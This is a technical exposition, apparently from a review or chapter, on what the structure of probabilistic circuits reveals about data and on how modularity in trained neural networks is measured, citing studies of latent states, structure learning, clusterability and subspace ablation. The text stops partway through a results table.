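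The data were 16-by-16-pixel crops from ImageNet32, a collection of photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Each crop has 768 variables, three colour values for each pixel. Shao and Liu built one tree from 20,000 images and used it for eight models, doubling the number of states from one model to the next, from 16 up to 2,048. All eight models had the same initialisation scheme and training recipe.

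A hidden variable below the root divides the observed variables into those beneath it and all the others. The two blocks are independent given the hidden variable's state, so the limit of log₂ h applies. For each of the 563 such divisions, Shao and Liu drew at least 50,000 samples from the model and averaged the logarithm of P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)). Decomposability allows the probabilities of both blocks to be computed exactly, so the only error in this measurement comes from sampling.

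At 2,048 states, the mean learned dependence was 3.62 bits, compared with a limit of 11 bits. Each doubling of the number of states added 0.23 bits on average, which puts the 16-state model at about 2 bits. No division in the largest model reached half its limit.

The models stopped there even though the photographs contained more dependence to learn. Shao and Liu estimated how much by training neural networks to take one block of a crop and pick out the crop's other block from 4,096 candidates. Performance on this task gives a lower bound on the mutual information in the data. The mean estimate was 8.37 bits, more than twice what the largest model had learned, and the data showed more dependence than the model at every division. The method cannot return more than log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits, so the true gap may be larger.

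The gap was widest when many variables lay beneath the hidden variable. For groups of two or three variables, the median estimate for the data was 4.89 bits, and for large groups it approached the 12-bit ceiling. The medians for the 2,048-state model stayed between 3.07 and 4.14 bits across all group sizes.

Since the models used less than half of their capacity, training seems to be a large part of the problem. Shao and Liu prove that standard training methods cannot separate latent states that start out identical, because identical states receive identical updates. The mutual information therefore stays at zero. In the formula for two products, this is the case where a₁ = a₂ and b₁ = b₂. Actual training runs escape this case through random starting weights or rounding errors, but the states still have to become different before they can carry any dependence. Capacity is also too small in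 places. At one division, the lower confidence limit for the data was 11.93 bits, more than the 11 bits that 2,048 states can carry.

Shao and Liu's mathematics also gives a way to say how much of a model lies in its sums. Compare the model with one that has the same distribution for each single variable but treats all the variables as independent. On data drawn from the model, the average gain in log-likelihood equals a sum of mutual informations, one for each split in any hierarchy that divides the variables down to single ones. The rain model has one split, and its gain is 0.32 bits per morning. If every split in an image model held overall, every term would be zero, and the model would consist of 768 unrelated distributions. Everything it represents about how pixels go together therefore depends on its sum nodes. (Adding up the 563 measured values would not give the total gain, because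 those divisions do not form such a hierarchy.)

We can also learn little about how good a model is from its splits. In a longer series of runs on a single tree, the average log-likelihood of a held-out crop rose from −2,753 nats with 16 states to −2,468 nats with 1,024 (a nat is about 1.44 bits), although both models divide the variables in exactly the same way. The limit and the formula for the gain are theorems, but the measured values come from one type of circuit and one image collection, and other models may use their states better.

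### What exact independence given the state is worth

One can reply that independence given the latent state is still exact information about the model. In state 1 of the rain model, the probability of a late train is exactly 0.9 whether or not it rains. In the image models, if three colour values lie beneath a hidden variable, anyone who knows its state can ignore the other 765 values when predicting those three. Peharz, Gens and colleagues prove that each hidden variable is likewise independent of everything outside its own part of the network, given the hidden variables above it. Even without knowing any state, one can tell from the structure that the values beneath a 16-state variable share at most 4 bits of information with the rest of the crop.

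I think this reply is right about the mathematics, but using the independence to make a prediction requires knowing the state, which nobody observes.

The state must be inferred, and the inference can be quite precise. Shao and Liu followed one hidden variable with 256 states during training. After 800 updates, the median uncertainty about an image's state was 0.82 nats, equivalent to a choice among about 2.3 equally likely states. However, the assignments were still changing, and only 48% of images had the same most probable state at update 800 as at update 400.

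Even a narrow inference does not describe the context. In the deterministic rain model, the context is "it rains", which a person can check by looking out of the window. In the image model, the context is a number from 1 to 256, unless someone finds a readable condition that picks out the same images.

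## Where the variable partitions come from and whether they are unique

The states of a hidden variable may have no readable meaning, but anyone can list the observed variables beneath it. Whether three colour values grouped under one hidden variable also belong together in the photographs depends on how the variables were split. An expert, a statistical test and a random number generator can all produce the same graph, and one cannot tell from the graph which of them did.

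### Splits from an expert's model

The oldest source of variable partitions is a model written by hand. Darwiche translated Bayesian networks into arithmetic circuits, and Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have since used such translations extensively.

Suppose a railway engineer believes that the season affects how many leaves lie on the track, that leaves delay trains, and that the season has no other effect on delays. Write S, L and T for the season, the leaves and the train, each with two values. One translation branches on the leaves:

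P(S, L, T) = Σ_b P(L=b) · [L=b] · P(S | L=b) · P(T | L=b)

Each product separates S from T, which expresses the engineer's belief that the season is irrelevant to delays once we know about the leaves. Another translation branches on the season:

P(S, L, T) = Σₐ P(S=a) · [S=a] · P(L, T | S=a)

These products can separate S from L and T because S has a fixed value within each branch, and a variable with a fixed value is independent of everything. The same split is therefore available for any distribution, whatever the engineer believes. The engineer's belief makes the factor P(T | L=b) the same in both seasons, so the two branches can share the nodes that compute it.

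Such empty splits are common. *Bayesian Structure Scores for Probabilistic Circuits* (Yang, Gala and Peharz, 2023) describes a widespread form of deterministic circuit in which every sum node branches on one observed variable and the products below separate that variable from the rest. If each branch allows only one value, the variable is constant within the branch and therefore automatically independent of the others there.

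A reader who knows the translation method can therefore recover some of what the engineer believed. But the circuit is only as reliable as the engineer on whether leaves really delay trains.

### Splits from statistical tests

The best-known method for learning splits from data is LearnSPN, which Gens and Domingos introduced in *Learning the Structure of Sum-Product Networks* (2013). It starts from a table with one row per observation and one column per variable.

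1. If the table has only one column, fit a simple distribution to it and stop.
2. Otherwise, test the variables for independence, usually in pairs, and link every pair that appears dependent. If the links leave two or more separate groups, create a product node with one child per group, and repeat the procedure on each group's columns.
3. If the links connect all the variables, divide the rows into clusters of similar observations. Create a sum node with one child per cluster, and repeat the procedure on each cluster's rows.

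In 100 mornings with the proportions of the rain model, 41 are wet with a late train, 41 are dry with a punctual one, nine are wet with a punctual train, and nine are dry with a late one. A chi-squared test of independence gives a value of about 41, far above the usual threshold of 3.84, so LearnSPN has to cluster the mornings. If it puts the wet mornings in one cluster and the dry ones in the other, rain no longer varies within either cluster, so LearnSPN then splits rain from lateness and produces the deterministic rain model. If it clustered the mornings by lateness instead, it would produce a different circuit with the same four probabilities.

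So a product node from LearnSPN means that a test on some subset of the rows did not detect a dependence between the groups. This is information about the data, but it is weaker than independence. The clusters shrink as the procedure goes on, which makes the tests less sensitive. A dependence as strong as the one between rain and delays gives a chi-squared value of 41 on 100 mornings, but only about 3.7 on nine. LearnSPN would then separate the two variables only because it had too few rows.

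Yang and colleagues point out that, in graphical models, methods based on independence tests are sensitive to statistical noise. They also criticise LearnSPN and several related methods for having no explicit objective. Ju (2026) adds in *SymCircuit* that greedy methods of this kind cannot recover from an early mistake because they never revisit a split.

### Trees of strong dependence

Hidden Chow-Liu trees, the image models of the previous section, are built from dependence between variables rather than independence. The Chow-Liu algorithm, as *Latent tree models* (2017) describes it, estimates the mutual information of every pair of variables, then links pairs from the strongest to the weakest, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the variables are connected. The resulting tree has the highest likelihood of any tree and is unique if all the mutual informations differ. Each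 variable in the tree is then given a hidden counterpart. The resulting circuit is structured-decomposable, as *Lossless Compression with Probabilistic Circuits* (2021) notes, so the tree fixes one hierarchy of splits for the whole model.

Each split in this hierarchy cuts the tree at one link. Because of how the algorithm chooses links, that link joins the pair of variables with the strongest estimated dependence across the cut. The two sides may therefore depend on each other heavily, which is nearly the opposite of what a product node suggests.

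Some trees fit the data better than others. In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, Shao and Liu built ten trees with different random seeds and trained a 512-state model on each. The best tree beat their baseline tree by 3.4 to 4.4 nats per image across seven model sizes. By comparison, doubling the states from 256 to 512 gained 26 nats on the baseline tree, and a better choice of starting weights gained 4 to 8 nats on the best tree.

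A small difference of four nats per image adds up to a very large one over thousands of images, so this is strong evidence that one tree fits better. But the comparison used only one type of model and one training method, and the starting weights affected the fit about as much as the choice of tree, or more.

### Image regions and random splits

A designer who works with images can choose splits without looking at any data, using the general knowledge that nearby pixels tend to be related. The original structure for images cut the picture repeatedly along horizontal and vertical lines (Peharz, Vergari and colleagues, 2019, *Random Sum-Product Networks*). A later version clustered pixels by their values across the dataset, so the regions could take other shapes and depended partly on the data.

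Peharz and colleagues asked how much the choice of splits matters. To build their models, called RAT-SPNs, they divide the variables at random into two halves, then divide each half the same way, down to a chosen depth. They repeat this several times with new random splits and join the results under one root. Each group of variables gets an array of sum nodes or input distributions, and training sets their parameters.

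The comparison covered 20 standard datasets. RAT-SPNs had a higher test log-likelihood than LearnSPN on 12 of them and a lower one on eight. ID-SPN, a more sophisticated relative of LearnSPN whose input nodes can represent direct interactions between variables, beat RAT-SPNs on 17. The table shows average test log-likelihoods (higher is better) for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | LearnSPN | Random splits | ID-SPN |
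|---|---|---|---|
| book | −35.89 | −34.68 | −34.14 |
| jester | −53.48 | −52.97 | −52.86 |
| pumsb | −24.78 | −32.53 | −22.41 |
| dna | −82.52 | −97.23 | −81.21 |
| ad | −19.73 | −48.47 | −19.05 |

*Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024), a review, summarises this line of work as showing that a large enough ensemble of random structures can perform about as well as a learned one. This holds for book and jester, so LearnSPN's good fit on those datasets is no evidence that its splits are meaningful. On dna and ad, however, LearnSPN was ahead by about 15 and 29 nats per observation, so its splits probably do reflect something in those data. These results are from 2019, for models with up to about 100,000 sum weights, and do not settle how the two approaches would compare in larger models.

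A random split by itself carries no information about the variables. The root's weights are more informative, because training sets how much weight each random split receives. If one split ends up with nearly all the weight, it probably fits the data better than the other splits that were drawn.

### Structure learning in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work, including Shao and Liu's, still chooses a structure once and then focuses on the parameters. Shao and Liu also cite a 2026 method by Wagner and colleagues that adapts the structure of deterministic circuits through online updates.

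Ju tries to learn a probability distribution over structures instead of choosing one. In SymCircuit, a Transformer writes a circuit as a sequence of tokens, and a grammar blocks any token that would break smoothness or decomposability. Reinforcement learning rewards structures that fit the data well. A user can sample several structures, average their predictions, and see how much the predictions differ.

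In theory, the best policy under a suitable training setting is the Bayesian posterior, which weights each structure by its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the data. The setting in Ju's experiments gives the data far less influence than Bayes' rule would, so the learned distribution is much broader than the posterior. The Transformer is also first trained to imitate circuits from LearnSPN, which serve as its prior.

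On NLTCS, a small standard dataset, SymCircuit closed 93% of the gap to LearnSPN but still performed slightly worse. Results on a dataset with 69 variables are preliminary. LearnSPN was still being used as a benchmark 13 years after its publication.

In 2023, Yang and colleagues instead gave structure learning an explicit objective. Their score for a deterministic circuit averages the likelihood of the data over all possible parameter values. An overly complex structure scores lower because many of its parameter values fit the data badly.

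### Four bits with an even number of ones

Better algorithms cannot always find the right split, because sometimes none exists. One example is the distribution over four bits A, B, C and D that gives probability 1/8 to each of the eight strings with an even number of ones, such as 0000 and 0101, and probability 0 to the other eight.

Let E(X, Y) be the distribution of two equal bits, with probability ½ each for 00 and 11. Let O(X, Y) be the distribution of two different bits, with probability ½ each for 01 and 10. The number of ones is even exactly when the pairs AB and CD are both equal or both different, so

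P = ½ E(A, B) E(C, D) + ½ O(A, B) O(C, D)

For 0101, the term with E is zero and the other gives ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. But the same reasoning works for the pairs AC and BD:

P = ½ E(A, C) E(B, D) + ½ O(A, C) O(B, D)

Both circuits are exact and have two latent states at the root. If we write out E and O as sums of products of indicators, each circuit has 23 nodes and 30 edges. In both circuits, the mutual information between the two sides of the split is exactly 1 bit, the most that two latent states allow.

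Both circuits are deterministic, and a person can easily state the context in each ("A equals B" in one and "A equals C" in the other). So we also can't choose between them by how readable their contexts are.

Swapping the names of B and C leaves the distribution unchanged but turns one circuit into the other. Any criterion that depends only on the distribution, and not on the variables' names, must therefore rate the two splits equally. There are also other candidates, since each of the 15 vtrees over four variables (ignoring left-right order) has an exact circuit with 23 nodes.

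The latent states do not show how the bits were generated either. One machine might toss three fair coins for A, B and C, and set D as a check digit that makes the number of ones even. Another might toss one coin to decide whether the two bits within each of the pairs AB and CD are equal or different, and then toss a coin for each pair to set its bits. Both machines produce this distribution. In the circuit that separates AB from CD, the root's latent state corresponds to a coin toss in the second machine but not in the first.

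The learning algorithms described above do badly here. Any two of the four bits are independent, so if LearnSPN's pairwise tests find no false dependence, it separates all four variables at once. The resulting model gives every string a probability of 1/16 and does not capture the parity rule.

A false positive in LearnSPN's independence tests would not help much. A equals B in exactly the same rows in which C equals D, so if A and B appear dependent by chance, C and D tend to as well. LearnSPN would then separate AB from CD as if the two pairs were independent, even though the values in each pair determine whether the values in the other are equal.

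For the Chow-Liu algorithm, all the true mutual informations are zero, so every tree scores the same. In a finite sample, random deviations of the estimates from zero determine which tree it returns. A Bayesian method can do better by giving the equivalent splits equal probability, which it will do if its prior treats the variables alike.

### Converting a circuit to another vtree

Parity is unusually symmetrical, but a circuit for any distribution can use a different vtree. Zhang and colleagues use a conversion before multiplying two circuits that can change a circuit's vtree to any other without changing its distribution.

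They first rewrite the circuit as a Bayesian network with one hidden variable for each inner node of the old vtree. Each hidden variable's value identifies which product node with that vtree node's scope is in use. The network has the same tree shape as the vtree.

For each group X of variables in the new vtree, they then look for a set C of hidden variables that blocks every path in the network between X and the remaining observed variables. Given the values of C, X is independent of those variables.

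The new circuit can now grow from the bottom up. Suppose the new vtree divides X into a left part X_l and a right part X_r, with blocking sets C_l and C_r. With suitably chosen blocking sets,

p(X | C) = Σ p(X_l | C_l) · p(X_r | C_r) · p(C_l, C_r | C)

where the sum runs over the values of the hidden variables that are in C_l or C_r but not in C. The last factor becomes a weight, and the other two have disjoint scopes, so every product node is decomposable and follows the new vtree.

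The difficulty is that the converted circuit may be much larger than the original. Let n be the number of variables and h the largest number of product nodes with the same scope. The original circuit has on the order of nh² edges. The converted circuit has at most on the order of nhᴹ, where M is the largest number of different hidden variables in C, C_l and C_r together at any step. If a step involves all n − 1 hidden variables, this bound is exponential in n.

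The parity circuit shows where the growth comes from. To separate AC from BD, we have to block the paths between A and B and between C and D by conditioning on the hidden variables for AB and CD. Each has four states, and eight of the 16 combinations can occur. The converted circuit therefore has eight products at its root, one for each permitted string, although the circuit written by hand needs only two. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their method is optimal.

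The size stays manageable when a few hidden variables are always enough to separate a scope from the other variables. In a contiguous circuit, every scope is an unbroken run of variables in some fixed order, such as the fifth to the twelfth word of a sentence. A hidden Markov model treats the sentence as a chain of hidden states, and the two states at the ends of any run of words separate it from the rest. M is then 3, and converting the model to any other contiguous vtree gives a size on the order of nh³. With 1,000 variables and h = 100, the circuit grows from roughly ten million edges to at most about a billion. If the original contiguous circuit has a balanced vtree instead of a chain, the known bound is quasi-polynomial.

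Every structured-decomposable circuit, contiguous or not, also has an equivalent of size nh³ whose depth grows logarithmically with n. A long chain of splits and a shallow tree can therefore represent the same distribution with a moderate difference in size. The conversion preserves determinism. Zhang and colleagues suggest that modellers might train a circuit with one structure and later change it to suit the questions they want to ask. The hierarchy would then be partly a matter of convenience.

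### When the distribution favours a split

Some distributions need far fewer latent states for one split than for another. Let A and C be independent fair coins, let B be a copy of A, and let D be a copy of C. Then P(A, B, C, D) = P(A, B) P(C, D), so separating AB from CD needs no sum node at the root. Separating AC from BD puts each coin on the opposite side from its copy, so the two sides share 2 bits, which requires at least four latent states.

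In Shao and Liu's formula for a model's gain over independence, the mutual informations at the splits add up to the same total whichever split comes first, so the hierarchy only affects how that total is divided among the splits.

| Distribution | First split | Bits at the first split | Bits at the lower splits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | AB from CD | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity | AC from BD | 1 | 0 | 1 |
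| Copies | AB from CD | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Copies | AC from BD | 2 | 0 | 2 |

For the copies, grouping A with B is a fact about the distribution, and a reader can rely on it however the modeller arrived at the split. For parity, the grouping is arbitrary, even though the circuit is exact. The difference only becomes visible when we compare each circuit with its alternatives. (Neural circuits raise a similar problem, because different subgraphs may account for the same behaviour.)

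In practice, such comparisons can cover only a few of the possibilities, since the 768 variables of an image crop have 2⁷⁶⁷ − 1 possible first splits. A modeller can still test a split against some plausible alternatives, and the result may be clear, as in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, where a badly matched vtree roughly doubled the prediction loss. A split that clearly beats the alternatives is good evidence about which variables are related in the data, but much weaker evidence about why. If A and B always agree, B may be a copy of A, A may be a copy of B, or both may depend on an unmeasured variable, and the same circuit fits all three cases.

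## What modularity means in a trained neural network

A program can check how a probabilistic circuit divides its variables by comparing scopes. The same check doesn't help with an ordinary fully connected network, because every neuron in the first hidden layer receives every input. All later neurons therefore depend on every input, so no two parts of the network have disjoint scopes. Researchers have used several other criteria to divide neural networks into modules. In their survey *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) found no universally agreed definition of modularity, only the shared idea that a thing divides into smaller parts.

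In a trained neural network, "modularity" can mean at least three things. The weights are modular if neurons form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections to the rest of the network. The units are modular if different groups of neurons perform different functions. The subspaces are modular if different functions depend on different directions in activation space, though they may use all the same neurons. A network can have one of these properties without the others, and each property has its own test.

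### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a trained network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and each connection is an edge whose weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight in the network. They look for a division of the neurons into k clusters X₁, …, X_k with a low normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

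Here W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total weight of the edges that leave cluster Xᵢ. We compute vol(Xᵢ) by adding up the weights of all edges at each neuron in the cluster, so an edge inside the cluster counts twice, once at each end. Each fraction is the share of a cluster's connection weight that leads outside it, and dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share.

Suppose neurons a and b feed neurons c and d. The connections from a to c and from b to d have weight 4, and the other two have weight 1. The clusters {a, c} and {b, d} each have volume 10, and the edges between them have a total weight of 2, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. If the same four weights are rearranged so that both of a's connections have weight 4 and both of b's have weight 1, the best division into two clusters has an n-cut of about 1.10.

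Filan and colleagues use this kind of rearrangement as a control. A network with a few large weights and many small ones may divide well by chance, so they shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network, and repeat at least 50 times. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so they use spectral clustering, a standard approximation. A trained network passes the test if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled versions.

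The table gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leaves the cluster, with each network divided into 12 clusters. Pruning removes the smallest weights, here 90% of all weights, and dropout switches off random neurons during training. The last three networks classify photographs, and the others classify handwritten digits.

| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 83.5% | 84.7% |
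| Fully connected, pruned | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Fully connected, dropout, pruned | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Small convolutional, pruned | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

All of these networks except the small convolutional one had lower n-cuts than nearly all of their shuffled versions. So the arrangement of their weights is not random, but the effect is small. Even in the fully connected network with dropout and pruning, about 70% of a cluster's connection weight leads outside it. Inception-V3 divides into clusters much better, but so do its shuffled versions, and Filan and colleagues attribute this to its architecture. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a preprint that the 2021 paper replaced, describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

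The clusters are related to learning. Networks trained on random images with random labels, which they could not learn, were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. When the random dataset was small enough to memorise, the networks that memorised it became clusterable.

It is less clear that clusters form because different parts of a network compute different things. Filan and colleagues put two digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum, so that a network could process each half separately. These networks exceeded their shuffled versions in clusterability by more than networks trained on two copies of the same digit class did. But a network trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines, which might also be expected to split in two, was no more clusterable than one trained on the lines alone.

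### Whether clusters of neurons do separate work

The weights alone cannot show what a cluster of neurons does. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) investigated this by clustering neurons according to their weights or the correlations between their activations. They then split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

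First they removed each group and measured the fall in accuracy. Clusters were more often among the most damaging groups to remove than chance would predict. But a typical cluster was not always more important than a random group. On a scale where 1 means equal importance, clusters based on weights averaged 1.21 in VGG-16 but 0.68 in a similar network trained on a smaller set of images.

Hod and colleagues then tested whether removing a cluster hurts some classes much more than others, as would happen if the cluster specialised in recognising cats, for example. Clusters were more selective than random groups in almost none of the conditions, and they were often less selective. However, the researchers could often construct an image that excited a whole cluster more strongly than a comparable image excited a random group. The neurons in a cluster therefore seem to respond to related features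 of the input, but the clusters do not specialise in different classes. Hod and colleagues recommend using their tests to choose groups for closer study, since the tests do not identify a cluster's task.

Csordás and colleagues (2021) looked for specialised sets of weights instead of neurons. Sun and Guyon describe the method as applying masks to a trained classifier's parameters to find the subset responsible for each class. Two classes can then use the same neuron through different weights, which is impossible if each neuron belongs to only one group.

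We can group neurons by the inputs they respond to or by their effect on the output. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tried both on small fully connected networks. They measured input similarity by, for example, the covariance of two neurons' activations, and output similarity by how changes in the neurons affect the last layer or the training loss. Different measures of the same kind of similarity usually gave similar clusters, but there was little agreement between the input-based and output-based clusters. This makes it hard to give a cluster one label, because neurons that detect similar things may contribute to different decisions, and a label that describes their inputs may be wrong about their role.

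### When separated wiring fails to separate function

If clusters in ordinary networks are weak, separating the wiring more strongly might produce specialised modules. Béna and Goodman (2025) tested this in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, using networks with two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module receives an image of a different digit. The network must report one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether they are both odd, both even, or one of each.

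The task suits a division of labour. Each module can recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit, which says whether that digit is odd or even. Béna and Goodman controlled the separation through p, the fraction of the possible connections between modules that exist. They measured it with Q, a standard score that compares the connections inside modules with what random wiring would give. For their networks,

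Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

This is 0 when every connection exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections between modules disappear.

To measure specialisation, they trained a separate readout to recognise each digit from each module's activations, since a specialised module should reveal only its own digit. They also removed one module at a time and, in a separate test, measured how much a module's activations changed when only one digit changed. By all three measures, specialisation was weak even at Q above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to p = 1/9, or about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. These connections can carry much more than the one bit the task requires, and nothing in the training discourages the modules from using them.

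The modules also specialised less if the two digits were often the same, because knowing one digit already gave information about the other. When both modules received both images, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise both digits. Specialisation also changed while the network processed a single input. With many connections between the modules, it collapsed as soon as they began to communicate, so the same module could count as specialised at one step and not at the next.

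These networks are tiny and their task is artificial, but the task was chosen to favour specialisation, which makes the negative result more convincing. A low n-cut or a high Q in a larger network is therefore weak evidence that its clusters perform separate functions.

### Functions that share neurons

Conversely, a network can have separate functions even when its neurons show no division of labour. In the earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees, no grouping of the neurons separates the features, but reversing the rotation does.

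Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this into a general test. They take a layer's activations h, apply a matrix Q (unrelated to the score above), and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_res)

The block z_A is for one function, z_B is for another, and z_res holds everything else. What counts as a module depends on which matrices are allowed:

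- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each function must have its own neurons.
- An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the activation space, so each function must have its own directions, at right angles to those of the other.
- An invertible matrix can also stretch and shear the space, so the directions need not be at right angles. A limit on the condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest stretch, prevents extreme distortions.

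Each family of matrices includes the one before it. As an example of the last case, suppose two neurons hold a + b and b, where a and b are the quantities that two tasks need. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives a, and the second activation is b. This map is invertible but not a rotation, and no rotation separates a from b. Removing the first neuron would destroy the information about a, and removing the second would leave only a + b, from which a can't be recovered.

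Saha and colleagues judge a division by double dissociation, a standard that comes from the study of brain injuries. If an injury impairs reading and spares speech, the damaged region may serve reading, or reading may be more fragile than speech. If a second injury elsewhere impairs speech and spares reading, fragility cannot explain both cases. However, Béna and Goodman cite work showing that double dissociations can mislead when they rest on damage to one region at a time.

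In a neural network, the injury is an ablation. At every time step, Saha and colleagues apply Q, set z_A to zero, transform the result back with the inverse of Q, and let the network continue. They do the same with z_B. Let s₁ and s₂ be the losses of accuracy on the tasks that the two ablations should impair, and c₁ and c₂ the losses on the tasks they should spare. The double dissociation index is

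DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0)

The index subtracts the larger side effect from the smaller intended loss, so one successful ablation cannot make up for a failed one. For example, intended losses of 0.5 and 0.4 with side effects of 0.1 and 0.05 give an index of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

The main test used recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step. Each had 256 neurons and learned 11 tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments. In one task, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it must report the stronger of two stimuli. Saha and colleagues chose these two tasks because they require different computations.

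In networks with the softplus activation function, a smooth version of the ReLU, 74% of neurons varied much more during one task than during the other. In networks with tanh, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, only 30% did, and earlier researchers had concluded that such networks lack modular structure.

| Division | DDI with softplus | DDI with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons grouped by their activity in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
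| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Saha and colleagues searched for a better grouping of the tanh neurons, but the best one they found raised the index only to 0.08 and did not separate the two tasks. A rotation separated them fairly well, so the absence of specialised neurons was not evidence that the two computations were mixed together.

The softplus column also shows that the search can miss the best invertible map. It found one that scored 0.70, against 0.73 for the rotation, even though every rotation is itself an invertible map. A low index may therefore mean that the search failed, and the network could be more modular than its score.

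A second experiment used ten tanh networks whose task was to report either the motion or the colour of moving coloured dots, depending on a cue. Neither grouping the neurons nor rotating the space gave an index much above zero, but invertible maps with 15 dimensions for each function gave an average index of 0.28. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and accuracy on colour by less than 4%, and removing the colour subspace had the reverse effect.

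### Evidence from retrieval

The results for vision and language models rest on a weaker test. For vision, Saha and colleagues combined photographs with painting styles and trained a map to put each picture's content in one subspace and its style in the other. They then looked up each test image's nearest neighbours in each subspace. With an invertible map on the vision model Swin-Base, neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. Rotations gave ratios of 7.2 for style and 2.6 for content, while permutations gave about 1 for both, meaning they did not separate style from content. Most other vision models behaved similarly, but in the ResNet family, style retrieval was weak in every subspace.

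For pictures that combined one animal's outline with another's skin texture, the content subspace retrieved images by shape and the style subspace retrieved them by texture. In language models, a similar method separated sentences with the same meaning from sentences with the same grammatical pattern.

Retrieval shows that a subspace contains information about style or meaning, but not that the model uses that subspace to classify an image or predict a word. In the motion and colour networks, a standard method found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion well, with an R² of 0.77, and another that did the same for colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network did not depend on those directions alone. For vision models, Saha and colleagues name ablation tests as a natural next step, for example removing the content subspace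 and checking whether object recognition suffers. So far, the causal evidence for modular subspaces comes from small recurrent networks.

### Whether the map finds the separation or creates it

A matrix for 256 neurons has 65,536 entries. A search over that many numbers might be able to separate any two tasks in any network, in which case the separation would result from the search rather than from the network's structure.

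For the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues tested this against random maps that stretch the space by the same amounts as the learned maps but in different directions. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps in that test. When they shuffled the correct answers before training the maps, the index was 0.010. In the vision model, shuffling the labels for content and style also gave no separation.

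The method also failed to separate pairs that should not be separable. The tasks of reporting the stronger of two stimuli and reporting it after a delay share their main computation. For this pair, the best index under any tested setting was 0.05 with softplus and 0.00 with tanh. In the vision model, the method could not separate the exact content of an image from the category of the digit shown, since the content determines the category.

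So researchers cannot use the map to create a separation at will. The map also does not change the network's weights, and the accuracy losses come from the network's behaviour on new trials. The separation is therefore a property of the network, but the method used to find it was far from neutral. The researchers trained the map on the correct answers for two tasks chosen in advance, and during training they kept the version that scored best on a rough measure of dissociation. The indices of 0.70 and 0.47 for invertible maps are also the highest across all the subspace sizes and distortion limits they tried.

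The controls do not show whether the division is unique. As with the vtrees for the parity distribution, other divisions might do equally well, and a different pair of tasks would give a different division of the same activation space. A double dissociation supports the claim that these two functions depend on separable directions in this network. It does not identify all the network's parts, and it does not explain how either computation works, which researchers hope to learn from neural circuits.

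### Training networks to be modular

Researchers can encourage modules during training instead of searching for them afterwards. Filan and colleagues added a penalty for high n-cut. In small pruned networks that classified digits, it reduced the n-cut from 7.1 to 5.5 and test accuracy from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but the networks were usually no more clusterable than their shuffled versions.

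Another method takes less computation because it only adjusts the starting weights, once, before training. It randomly assigns the neurons to ten groups, then weakens the weights between groups and strengthens those within them. In pruned fully connected networks trained on digits, this lowered the n-cut from 8.9 to 5.8 with essentially no change in accuracy. It had little effect on convolutional networks.

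Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives neurons positions in space and penalises long connections, so neurons that work together tend to end up close together. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, and adds methods for finding the modules and identifying their functions. Because the penalty acts on the wiring, Béna and Goodman's result applies here too, and researchers still have to test whether the modules do separate work.

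Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, act on the use of the modules and leave the wiring free. They divide a layer of 512 neurons into four modules. For each image, only the module with the strongest total activation stays on, much as only one child of a deterministic sum node is non-zero. Let q(x) be the network's distribution over modules for image x, computed from the strengths of their activations, and let H be entropy. The training loss is

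L = L_task + 0.1 [average of H(q(x)) − H(average of q(x))]

The first entropy is low when each image mainly uses one module. The second is high when the images together use all the modules equally, which prevents one module from dominating. No module is assigned specific classes in advance.

Rossigneux and Haroun compared this with ordinary training and with a clusterability penalty from 2025 that concentrates the weights within predefined groups. The networks classified photographs into 100 classes. The third column of the table gives the mutual information between an image's class and its strongest module, which can be at most ln 4 = 1.39 nats. For the last column, they assigned each class to the module it used most, removed one module at a time, and subtracted the accuracy lost on other classes from the accuracy lost on the module's own classes.

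| Training | Accuracy | Information about the class | Ablation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 nats | 10.6 points |
| Clusterability penalty | 57.7% | 0.05 nats | 21.9 points |
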